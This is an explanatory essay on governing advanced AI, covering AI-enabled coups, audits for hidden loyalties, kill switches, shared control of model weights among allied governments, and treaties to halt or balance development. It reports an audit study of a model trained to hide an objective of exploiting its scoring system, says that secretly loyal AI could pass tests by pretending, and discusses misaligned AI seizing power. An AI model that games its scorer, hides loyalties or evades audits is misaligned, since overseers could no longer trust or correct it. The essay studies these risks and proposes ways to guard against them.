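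Amodei suggests several such laws. Courts or a legal review panel might hold an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and developers might train those weapons to respond to lawful oversight. He would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the country. When the government takes regulatory or legal action against people, he would also give them access to AI at least as capable as the AI it uses against them, which would weaken the advantage of exclusive access.

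A switch that let a court disable the government's AI weapons would be a stronger check than a court order, because the government could not ignore it. But the judges would have to learn of the abuse in time, and the switch would have to work even if the people who built the weapons were part of the plot. The switch would also be a valuable target for foreign hackers. A ban on using these weapons inside the United States would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the first armed drone on an American street would be evidence of a violation.

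### Searching for hidden loyalties

An AI with secret loyalties can pass a test of whether it follows the rules by pretending to follow them. *AI-enabled coups* therefore recommends guarding against secret loyalties with audits by people independent of the developer's leadership.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well such an audit might work. They trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

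Four teams are too few for a reliable success rate, and the people who hid this objective were not trying to defeat the world's best auditors. But the result suggests that a government or customer who can only use a model may be unlikely to find what its developer has hidden. Auditors need the weights, the training data and records of who changed them. Each member of a coalition would have a reason to insist on this access for its own experts, while the officials who grant it in a national project might be the people auditors should suspect.

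Auditors will increasingly use AI to search for hidden loyalties, and an auditing model from the same developer could share the loyalty it is looking for. Buying AI from several independent suppliers would help protect both audits and the armed forces. If one supplier's model had a hidden loyalty, it would control only part of the army. That protection disappears if all the suppliers adapt the same pre-trained model, as they would in the hybrid arrangement that some of Forethought's readers favour.

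The third safeguard is to give more people access to the strongest AI. A legislature with AI as good as the president's could check the president's claims about an emergency, and a court could examine how officials had used the AI. Only some institutions would need this access. A project could keep its weights secure and still let legislators, judges and auditors use its best model on its own computers. They would need a guarantee that the project could not give them a weaker version or cut them off during a crisis.

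### Safeguards inside a single project

If the government merged AGI development into one project, the checks would have to come mostly from within the government. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose how those checks might work.

Her central proposal is a civilian board of technical experts that an act of Congress would empower to forbid the training of a larger model or some uses of an existing one. Developers would have to present evidence of safety before training began, after its first stage, before the project used the model internally, and before it gained access to new systems or data. A supermajority would have to approve each step.

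One of her models for the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members. The president appoints them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. If the AGI board had five members on those terms and needed four votes to approve a new AI model, the president's party could not approve one alone. That would be a real check, provided the president could not leave seats empty or dismiss members who voted no.

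Staff would also have ways to object. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, though longer pauses would need approval from more and more senior people, up to the board. For less urgent disputes, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a three-person panel, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, reviews technical disagreements. A representative could speak for objectors who wanted to stay anonymous. She would also strengthen whistleblower law, which now protects contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger", because such a danger is hard to prove for AI.

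An internal audit team would check whether the project followed its own rules, perhaps under a special inspector general like the one who monitored reconstruction in Afghanistan. That office's independence would depend on the president. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general. A federal judge ruled in September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the officials who had sued.

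These measures mostly address unsafe AI and theft by outsiders. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the risk of concentrated power as important but outside her subject, and she wants the board to judge technical safety, not what the government does with the AI. This is reasonable, because a board that also decided strategy would itself be dangerously powerful. But a model that obeyed every presidential order might easily pass the board's tests. The project would need a second body, outside the executive, to review how officials used the AI, and its members would need to see the actual instructions they gave it.

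She does ask the project to prepare for an "internal coup", in which people inside it try to use the AI to take power. The response might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. This could work against a rogue director, but not against a president leading the coup, who would command the intervention and could declare the loyal staff to be the plotters. The plan would have to specify who else could shut the project down and give them the physical means to do it.

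Even a well-designed oversight system could fail if AI research moves too fast. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that if AI made research 30 times as fast, the project might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. She recommends a hard limit on how much AI may accelerate the work. A project with a comfortable lead could keep that limit, but one that feared China was close behind would be tempted to drop it.

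### Would democracies resist?

Many people doubt that a coup could succeed in an established democracy, with or without AI. They can point to South Korea, where President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the night of 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got into the building and voted to end martial law within about three hours, and Yoon gave in before dawn. The constitutional court removed him from office four months later.

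This shows that democracies can react very quickly, but the reaction here depended partly on soldiers not carrying out an order. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, and he did not do it. Robots that obeyed the president might have cleared the chamber before the vote. The example supports confidence in democracies that still have human soldiers, and gives them a strong reason to keep some. A legislature could require that humans, rather than machines, guard its building and the courts and approve any use of force at home, while still allowing automated weapons against foreign armies.

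Seizing a large federal country would also be harder than seizing a single capital. American states, for example, have their own police and officials, and nobody could replace them all at once. The holder of a decisive lead might overcome their resistance if its AI could disable communications or persuade people that nothing illegal had happened. How likely that is depends on capabilities nobody has yet seen, so confidence either way seems premature.

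Another objection is that keeping several developers might not disperse power much, and Forethought itself asks how far power would concentrate anyway. The developers could collude, or one government could control them all. Three companies under one government could still check one another's chief executives, but they would be a much weaker check on a president who commanded all three. Someone who mainly fears the president should therefore put more effort into giving the legislature and courts access to AI than into keeping several companies.

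Others think proliferation is the greater danger, because a would-be dictator needs a rare combination of position, skill and luck, while any of millions of people could do great harm with a model that can help design a pandemic. This is a serious reason not to publish the strongest weights, but a weaker reason to deny access to a court or a parliamentary committee, which could use a version that refuses to help with biological weapons. Amodei worries about both, but thinks large, established actors using AI to seize power are probably the greater danger. Someone who expects attacks with engineered diseases to become easy soon, and coups to remain difficult, could reasonably worry more about proliferation.

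The danger from a coup also overlaps with the danger that AI escapes control. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on LessWrong, one commenter noted that if AI seized a country for someone and then handed over power, this would be evidence that its developers had succeeded in aligning it. But they also expected an attempted coup to make it much easier for misaligned AI to take power for itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI to carry out the seizure and could not easily have people supervise it. Keeping the plot secret from soldiers, officials and auditors would also exclude the people most likely to notice that the AI was misaligned.

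## How would a coalition of democracies share control?

Each government in a coalition would have reason to stop the others from misusing the AI. Whether it could do so depends on details such as how many votes it has, where the data centres are and who can switch them off.

William MacAskill worked out these details in a proposal that Forethought published in January 2026. He calls his support for the plan tentative, and he has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be mild and that ordinary commercial incentives would be enough to align AI. He modelled the plan on Intelsat, the treaty organisation that built the first worldwide satellite network.

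### What allies would bring

American companies design the best AI chips and run the largest cloud services, but companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan dominate the steps between chip design and cloud services. Belfield adds that Britain and Canada could contribute researchers, and that Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity for industry. A project that pooled these resources would probably be further ahead of China than a purely American one. The larger lead could give it time to pause during an intelligence explosion, and MacAskill thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable.

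A coalition would also be more legitimate than a single country, though not by much. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 9 per cent of the world's population, compared with 4.2 per cent for the United States alone. He concedes that this is unjust to most of humanity and defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to get any real international control. The better argument for a coalition is that its members could check one another.

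### How Intelsat shared power

In the early 1960s the United States was losing the space race but led in communications satellites, and it could have built a worldwide network alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the Kennedy administration chose to share the network because it wanted a quick propaganda victory and influence in developing countries. It also wanted to forestall AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, which was planning a network that would mainly have served rich countries.

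In 1962 Congress created COMSAT, a private company with a public mission. Six of its 15 directors represented telephone and telegraph companies, six represented the public, and the president appointed three. Within a month the U.S. government decided to keep the United Nations and developing countries out of the negotiations over a global satellite network. It feared that the Soviet Union would stall and that poorer countries would demand one vote each. In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. COMSAT managed the network and hired other companies to build it. The first satellite went up in 1965, and by 1969 the network covered every continent, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

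A country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the network. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes and was guaranteed at least 50.5 per cent, so nothing could pass without it. But fourteen kinds of important decision also needed 12.5 percentage points from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If members were still deadlocked after 60 days over a matter such as a budget or a launch, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members took most decisions unanimously.

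In return for this early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. They also made it easier for members to set up regional networks. Competition from those networks and from fibre-optic cables eventually weakened Intelsat, and it became a private company in 2001.

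Intelsat shows that a dominant country will sometimes accept limits on its power. But when the United States signed, its technological lead was widely expected to shrink, so it gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. An intelligence explosion could make the American lead grow instead. MacAskill's draft treaty would also be interim, with permanent terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI, a country with a decisive lead would have little reason to accept a cap of 40 per cent.

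Intelsat's members also had less to fear from one another than members of an AI coalition would. Their armed forces built separate satellite systems, and no member could have used Intelsat's satellites to overpower the others.

### The plan for AGI

The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group, despite its importance to chipmaking, so that China might join later. China and Taiwan could both buy shares.

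The project would hire one or more existing companies to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Members would need its approval to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times as many as were used to train GPT-4. They would also have to let inspectors confirm that the model could not do much AI research.

Countries outside the project would be "in good standing" if they kept to the same limit and did not attack members. They would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the AI and a promise that nobody would use it to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade.

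The project would reserve 10 per cent of its equity for countries in good standing, dividing half of it equally among them and half by population. If every country qualified, India would get about 0.9 per cent. New Zealand, with about 5 million people, would hold about twice India's share if the eight smaller founders divided their stake equally.

Half of the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that at least six founders had to cooperate to decrypt them. A standard way to do this, called Shamir's secret sharing, hides the decryption key *s* in a formula with five random numbers:

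f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Any six of these values are enough to work out the formula, including *s*. Five founders working together learn nothing about the key, because every possible key remains equally likely.

### Who could outvote whom?

The equity, which also determines the votes, would be divided as follows.

| Holder | Share of equity |
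|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| For sale to other countries, companies and individuals | 23% |

Under the proposal, ordinary decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions include what values the AI should have, when to deploy it and whether to release its weights. They need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

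The United States could veto any major decision, because the other members together have only 48 per cent of the votes. Any four founders could also block one, because the remaining five would be too few to pass it. Four of the smaller founders might together hold just 7.5 per cent of the equity, so the founder rule gives them far more power than their votes do. To pass a major decision, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15, so the nine could just pass one without the other members if they all agreed.

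The draft treaty that accompanies the proposal is weaker because it requires two-thirds of the votes for a major decision but leaves out the founder rule. Companies and individuals could buy shares but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and those shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent, and could make every major decision alone. The same problem could arise on the first day, because the project would sell these shares in stages.

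It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote, since the treaty lists influence over decisions among the benefits of full membership.

| Equity that carries votes | US share of the votes | Could the US pass a major decision alone under the draft treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | No |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Yes |
| Only the nine founders' equity | 77.6% | Yes |

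In the last two cases, the United States could drop the rule that the AI must not be loyal to any single country, and could even amend the treaty. Giving it this power was presumably an oversight. Adding the founder rule to the treaty would fix it, and so would requiring a fixed number of votes from other members, as Intelsat did.

Selling shares to governments would also help bring the American share below two-thirds. The project would have to sell them just over 1 of the 23 points if countries in good standing could vote, and just over 11 if they could not.

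### A partnership in which Washington decides

Belfield expects allies to get less than this. He thinks any voting system would risk deadlock or the United States being outvoted, so Washington would probably make the decisions and only notify or consult its partners, who could object or leave.

His partnership would grow in stages. Members would order the next generation of AI chips in advance, build a data centre with them and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, they would repeat the process with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years. Chipmakers would give the partnership priority and might eventually sell it their newest chips exclusively for a time. Private developers would then have to join, build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models, though no law would forbid them to compete.

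Belfield ranks an allied partnership, private companies and a national project on seven properties, with lower ranks being better. The partnership's ranks add up to 10, while those of the other two add up to 16 each. He marks companies down on safety because competition and investors push them to hurry and others would bear some of the harm from an accident. A national project is the most secure, but other countries would fear it, and a few officials could misuse it against their own democracy.

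Adding up ranks gives every property equal weight and treats the properties as independent. But the partnership's high ranks for safety, peace and resistance to misuse all depend largely on several governments sharing control. If the US government only consults its allies, the partnership may not deserve any of those ranks.

Consulting allies would still provide some restraint. Several parliaments would debate the project's cost, so it could not be as secret as the Manhattan Project. It would also be hard to plan a surprise attack while keeping allies informed. But the allies' threat to leave is strongest at the beginning, when the project still needs their money and chips. A country that left after the project had AGI might lose its influence without slowing the project.

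Dario Amodei proposed a looser arrangement in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. In his "entente" strategy, democracies would secure the chip supply chain, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to achieve military superiority and offer its benefits to more and more countries in return for their support. Eventually even their worst adversaries might find it better to accept the offer than to keep competing.

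The entente does not require a joint project, so companies like Amodei's could keep building the AI. Amodei explains what democracies should do with a lead, but not how Canada or Japan could stop the United States or a company from misusing it. The physicist Max Tegmark called the strategy a delusion, arguing that whoever wins such a race is likely to lose control of the AI. A joint project faces the same objection unless it uses its lead to slow down.

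### Could the United States take the project for itself?

MacAskill worries most that the United States might seize the project's data centres once AGI exists. Dividing the decryption key would protect stored copies of the model. But a data centre has to decrypt the model to run it, so soldiers who captured a working data centre might get the weights from its chips, unless engineers had designed the hardware to prevent this.

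The allies would then have to rely on their kill switches, which would need to work from abroad and take effect before anyone could disconnect them. If any one of the nine leaders could shut the project down, and each switch had a 1 per cent chance a year of being hacked or misused, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be nearly 9 per cent a year. Requiring several leaders to act together would reduce that risk but make it harder to stop a real seizure in time.

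The key-sharing rule also lets the allies continue without the United States. Any six of the eight smaller founders could decrypt the weights and run the model on the computers outside America. An American government that seized its half of the project would therefore not have the only copy of the model. This would discourage a seizure but might also discourage the United States from signing. A milder version would give each founder its own portion of the chips and the ability to destroy only those. The United States might find that easier to accept, but the American chips would keep running after a seizure.

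In June 2026, the United States showed that it could suddenly cut off its allies' access to advanced AI. According to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Anthropic had announced that it would give governments and institutions in 15 partner countries access to Mythos, its most advanced model. Less than two weeks later, the US government told the company to cut off all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. The government later lifted the restriction.

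Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the US government was worried about domestic cybersecurity and used export controls because they were the strongest tool available at short notice. In his view, officials did not seriously consider the effect on allies. Those allies were customers without treaty rights, so the episode does not show that the United States would break an agreement. But it suggests that allies' interests might count for little in a hurried decision, and an intelligence explosion could require many such decisions.

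### Delay, spies and China

Intelsat's founders took two years to agree, which is quick for a treaty but might be too slow once an intelligence explosion had begun, so the founders of an AGI project would have to sign beforehand. During the explosion, even a 60-day wait like Intelsat's could be harmful. MacAskill would limit delays by letting the United States make ordinary decisions alone, but deploying a model would still need wide agreement. A delay might make the project safer if it were far ahead, but otherwise the project might lose its lead.

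More countries would also mean more people for spies to recruit. The usual example is Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist who passed Manhattan Project secrets to the Soviet Union. Belfield points out that several Americans did so too, and that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies. He would keep the data centres in the United States and let American agencies guard them. That would make theft harder but an American takeover easier, so MacAskill wants to spread the data centres out.

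China could join MacAskill's project or stay outside it in good standing, but either way it would have to stop training frontier models without the project's permission. China would probably refuse, because its developers are only months behind and the United States would hold most of the votes. It would then face a coalition that controlled almost the entire chip supply chain. China might find this coalition more threatening than a purely American project and be more tempted to sabotage it.

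Belfield thinks the partnership could reassure China by sharing edited versions of its risk assessments and test results. A joint project would have to produce these for its own members anyway. The edited versions would help only if China believed the members had not agreed to leave out the alarming parts.

### Why would Washington join?

MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost \$1 trillion by the end of the decade if the trend continues. Members would pay in proportion to their equity, except that countries in good standing would apparently get their 10 per cent free. The United States, with 52 per cent of the equity, would therefore pay 52/90 of the cost, or about \$580 billion. This would save money only for a government that already plans to pay for AGI, and private investors now pay for nearly all American frontier AI.

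Access to talent and chips is a better reason for the United States to share control with its allies. Some researchers might refuse to work on a project that would leave one country dominant. Allies could also promise the project the first chips off the production line, or threaten to withhold the Dutch machines needed to make them. Allies have more bargaining power over AI than they had over Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, because the United States did not depend on them for satellite technology.

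That power is greatest in what Winter-Levy calls "Chokepoint World", where AI advances quickly and the best models are far better than cheap alternatives. But the power might not last, because a software-driven intelligence explosion could run on the chips already in American data centres. Allies would therefore have to bargain early, when the threat would seem most extreme.

Allies could also threaten to build a rival project. Belfield imagines one with Dutch and East Asian chips, British and Canadian researchers, and Canadian, French and Scandinavian electricity. But he considers this very much a second-best option. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for protection from China, and he doubts that Britain or France could protect them instead.

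MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little. It would still control ordinary decisions, but the founder rule and the kill switches would be significant concessions. They are what make the plan better than an American project with foreign investors, and the United States would probably try hardest to remove them.

For now, the US government treats allies mainly as customers. It has concentrated on exporting American AI and on agreements with individual countries, such as India and Japan, according to the Atlantic Council's *Allies and partners*. But the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition at the G7 summit in June, and Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*.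 At a closed meeting in Ottawa that week, one speaker said that people at the leading AI companies doubted the American government's good faith and wanted other countries to act.

### What allies and middle powers did in 2026

Most joint efforts by democracies have concerned testing AI rather than building it. Leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), published on 21 September. They want companies to test models before release and let independent evaluators examine them. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and explore creating an international institution that could set standards.

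Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands were among the first to sign, so four of MacAskill's nine founders already shared a position. Nine more countries soon joined, according to The Independent Singapore's *Singapore Prime Minister Lawrence Wong*, but the United States and China did not. At a follow-up meeting in October, Wong suggested a pilot scheme for reporting AI failures and near misses, as airlines do.

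In November, French President Emmanuel Macron gathered a wider group online. According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, it included the British, Canadian and Japanese prime ministers and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that seven companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a statement supporting independent assessments, but that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

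To give such demands some force, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members should admit AI companies to their combined markets only if the companies pass safety tests and audits (summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). This could work only while the companies need foreign customers.

Some governments also want to build AI. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called for like-minded countries to build the technology together as well as govern it, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain and Norway agreed in November to explore sharing computing infrastructure and developing military AI together. Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave* reports that Finland and Estonia asked the EU to invest in European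 frontier models as a basis for influence over AI's future.

The EU's current plans are much smaller than that ambition. It is raising about €30 billion for seven large AI data centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*, far less than Anthropic alone has agreed to spend on cloud services. The European Commission estimates that "tech sovereignty" would take at least €500 billion of investment, but this figure covers more than frontier AI, and the Commission has not yet proposed how to pay for it. Leicht would still rather allies made themselves useful to the American AI industry and negotiated secure access. But he argues that if the frontier matters as much as it seems to and the United States stays this unpredictable, allies could only become independent by having a frontier model of their own.

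## Should a worldwide body lead, or should no one?

If a coalition of democracies held a decisive lead, China and most of humanity would have no control over it. Governments could avoid this by giving the lead to a body open to every major power, or by preventing anyone from gaining a decisive lead. Either way, the United States and China would have to limit what they build, and each would want proof that the other was doing the same.

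### One laboratory for the whole world

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a single, highly secure laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI. Member states would ban anyone outside the laboratory from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, about a twentieth of the number used to train GPT-4. They would order cloud companies to block larger training runs, keep a register of AI chips, and refuse to sell chips to non-member countries. Companies could still build narrow AI, such as systems that read medical scans.

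The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people can understand and control. It would build a more capable model only after proving that the last one was safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that safer designs would lose to ordinary ones in open competition, so the laboratory could move this slowly only if the ban held.

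If the ban did hold, the laboratory would eventually gain a decisive lead by design. Who commanded it would then matter a great deal, but the proposal gives much more detail on how to guard the laboratory than on how its members would vote. Researchers would work in separate compartments, cut off from the internet, and even member states might not see the most sensitive work. That would make theft harder, but it would also keep out the foreign experts best placed to find a secret loyalty. Singapore, which the proposal suggests as a possible host, is less likely than the United States to seize the laboratory, but it could not stop a great power that tried.

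A narrower ban might be easier to accept, since industry would have less to lose. One paper in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that an international project should monopolise only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage others to build AI that is good at things like forecasting. But the author is unsure whether developers can separate these abilities, and a model that is very good at general reasoning and programming may be good at AI research too.

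### What a "CERN for AI" would leave open

People use "CERN for AI" for several different plans. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) suggests a joint project for safety research. Some European versions would instead build AI so that Europe depends less on American companies. Neither kind of plan would stop anyone else from building AGI.

CERN doesn't stop competitors either, and the American laboratory Fermilab ran a rival collider for decades. CERN's members share the cost of machines that few of them would buy alone, and each has one vote on its council. Hausenloy and colleagues also compare their proposed laboratory to ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. ITER has a kind of monopoly without a ban because it is too costly and complex for any single country to copy. An AI laboratory wouldn't have that kind of monopoly, because several companies can already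 pay for frontier training.

CERN's founding convention also excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Those rules would suit research on how to test AI or inspect data centres, and China could join such a project without receiving a frontier model. A laboratory whose most important result was a set of dangerous model weights would need different rules. Even safety research can be risky to publish. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a method for getting the same ability from a smaller model might also make the largest models much more capable.

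### What happened to the Baruch Plan

The United States once offered to give up a monopoly on a decisive technology. In June 1946, when no other country had atom bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with uranium mining, and could inspect any country. Once these controls worked, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no great power could veto the punishment.

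The plan made inspection simpler. If the authority alone may enrich uranium, any national enrichment plant is a violation, and inspectors need not work out what it is for. A ban on all large training runs outside one laboratory would have the same advantage.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then work out the controls, and they would keep the veto. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors might have identified targets for bombing, and the authority would have answered to a United Nations in which the Americans could usually count on a majority. Stalin was also already building his own bomb. The UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by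 ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe drew lessons about AI from this history in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They find that radical plans for international control can win wide support when a technology seems to threaten everyone's survival, but that the support may be weak or cynical. They think secrecy probably harms cooperation because it distorts public debate. They expect governments to muddle through such a period rather than follow a grand strategy.

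Agreeing on the order of steps would be a problem for AI too. China would not want to reveal its data centres while the United States kept training, and the United States would not want to stop before it had seen them. But the two countries are much closer in AI than they were in nuclear weapons in 1946, so they could make similar concessions at the same time. Ownership would be a harder problem, because the American government owned its bombs, while private companies own the leading AI models and would fight to keep them.

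### Vetoes, autocracies and delay

Unlike an American-led coalition, a worldwide body could give China less reason to race against the leading project or sabotage it, because China would partly own the project. The body would also represent people whom a coalition leaves out.

A worldwide body would include governments that do not answer to their people. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy, estimated in 2025 that 72 per cent of the world's people lived in autocracies. If the body allotted votes by population, autocratic governments would hold most of them. Members would still have good reason to stop one another from controlling the AI alone, but they might easily agree to let each government use it against its own citizens. Members of a democratic coalition would be less likely to accept this.

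Whether a veto is harmful depends on what it can block. If any major power could block the training of a more capable model, the project would advance only when all of them thought it safe, and delay would do little harm as long as there were no rivals. If a power could also block inspections or penalties, it could protect a secret project of its own, and every delay would help that project catch up. A worldwide body should therefore allow vetoes over training but not over enforcement. The Soviet Union rejected that limit on enforcement vetoes, however, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to accept it now.

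### An agreed halt

Governments could instead agree that nobody may build superintelligence for now. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's technical governance team, contains a draft treaty for this. The United States and China would run an executive council and could admit other powers later. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

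OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, both from 2025, each took four or five times as much computing power to train as the upper limit would allow. People could keep using existing models, so the leader would keep its best ones, and a follower could not legally train their equals. The halt would therefore preserve the present gaps between countries, which are far from decisive.

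A limit on computing power would gradually stop working if algorithms kept improving. With the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite, a run of size *C* would after *t* years achieve what once took

*C* × 3ᵗ

After five years of improvements in methods, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve 243 times as much as at the start, equivalent to about 12 GPT-4 training runs. The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better general methods. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

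A halt would also have to be worldwide. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. Treaty members would therefore pressure countries that refused to join, beginning with export controls and sanctions. If those failed, members could take stronger action to disrupt a forbidden project, so the treaty itself might lead to war.

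One objection is that a system for tracking chips and questioning scientists would be useful to a police state. Scher and colleagues reply that the present path is worse because, if anyone could control the first superintelligence, it would be perhaps one to ten people. This reply is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but less so to anyone who expects slow progress and several competing developers, because they would be accepting the surveillance to prevent a danger that may never arise.

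The treaty also becomes harder to design as AI improves. The draft focuses on training because Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone has an AI that can automate much of AI research. Once such an AI exists, merely running it would be dangerous, and inspectors would have to control what people used it for. AI already does a growing share of this research, so a treaty signed in a few years might need to be much more intrusive than the draft.

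### A balance without a leader

Several powers could also keep building AI while making sure none got too far ahead. This would let everyone use better AI and would not require research bans. But the powers would have to stay closer together as progress sped up. If progress became ten times as fast, a follower now four months behind would have to be only 12 days behind to keep the same gap in capability.

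The leader could share its models or wait for the others to catch up. Governments could also keep the chip supply chain spread across several countries, so that each could withhold something the leader needed. President Trump has rejected sharing. In September 2026 he claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead and said, "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Most leaders in his position would probably feel the same.

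The nuclear balance is less demanding because a country does not need as many warheads as its rival, only enough that it could still retaliate after an attack. If defence against advanced AI is similarly easy, countries a little behind will be safe and a balance may last without much effort. If attack is easier than defence, even equal powers would be tempted to strike first.

A balance between governments also does not help people whose own government has no checks on it. It does not reduce the danger of AI escaping control either, because every government would still be building more capable systems. People who mainly fear misaligned AI therefore tend to prefer a halt, while those who mainly fear a single ruler are more drawn to a balance.

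### Deciding when an explosion is close

William MacAskill suggests postponing the choice until it is more urgent. Under his plan, published by Forethought, governments would define in advance what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion. A panel of experts would use benchmarks and economic data to decide whether AI had crossed that threshold. The United States would then pause frontier development for one month and hold an international convention. Other countries could send delegates if they also paused, let others verify the pause and did not steal model weights.

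The delegates would draft treaties on whether to develop AI further, who should have access to it, how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers, and who owns resources in space. MacAskill thinks a definite starting point would make it easier for politicians to act. They would also have better evidence than they have now, and better AI to advise them. The United States would keep its lead through a one-month pause if that lead was much longer than a month.

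A month is very short for all this. The conference that completed the UN Charter in 1945 took two months, and it began with a draft that the great powers had prepared the year before. The convention could last longer, but only if the pause held. The panel might also declare an explosion too early, or too late because a company had kept its best model private. And if the United States later gained a decisive lead, nobody could make it obey the treaties. MacAskill replies that it might choose to obey them, or that the treaties could require countries to do further development jointly. The second answer is better, provided the joint project begins before the American lead becomes decisive.

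### Could anyone check?

All four arrangements need some way to detect cheating.

| Arrangement | What countries would have to check | How far they could do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide laboratory | That nobody else trains a large model, and that the laboratory is honest with its members | Partly, with inspectors inside data centres |
| Halt | That nobody trains a large model or does forbidden research | Partly for training; poorly for research |
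| Balance | How capable each rival's best private model is | Hardly at all without the rival's help |
| Convention | That every participant has paused for a month | Partly, if inspectors are ready beforehand |

Chips are the easiest thing to check, because only a few companies make the advanced ones and frontier training needs thousands of them. Scher and colleagues propose finding existing chips through sales records, electricity use, informers and surprise inspections. But locating the chips does not show what they are being used for. Chips that could report their use reliably from a distance are at an early stage of development, so inspectors would at first need continuous access to the data centres. Neither country currently gives the other such access.

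Hausenloy and colleagues thought a ban would need no new monitoring inside each country, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs. But Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so governments would rely on these developers to report their own training runs.

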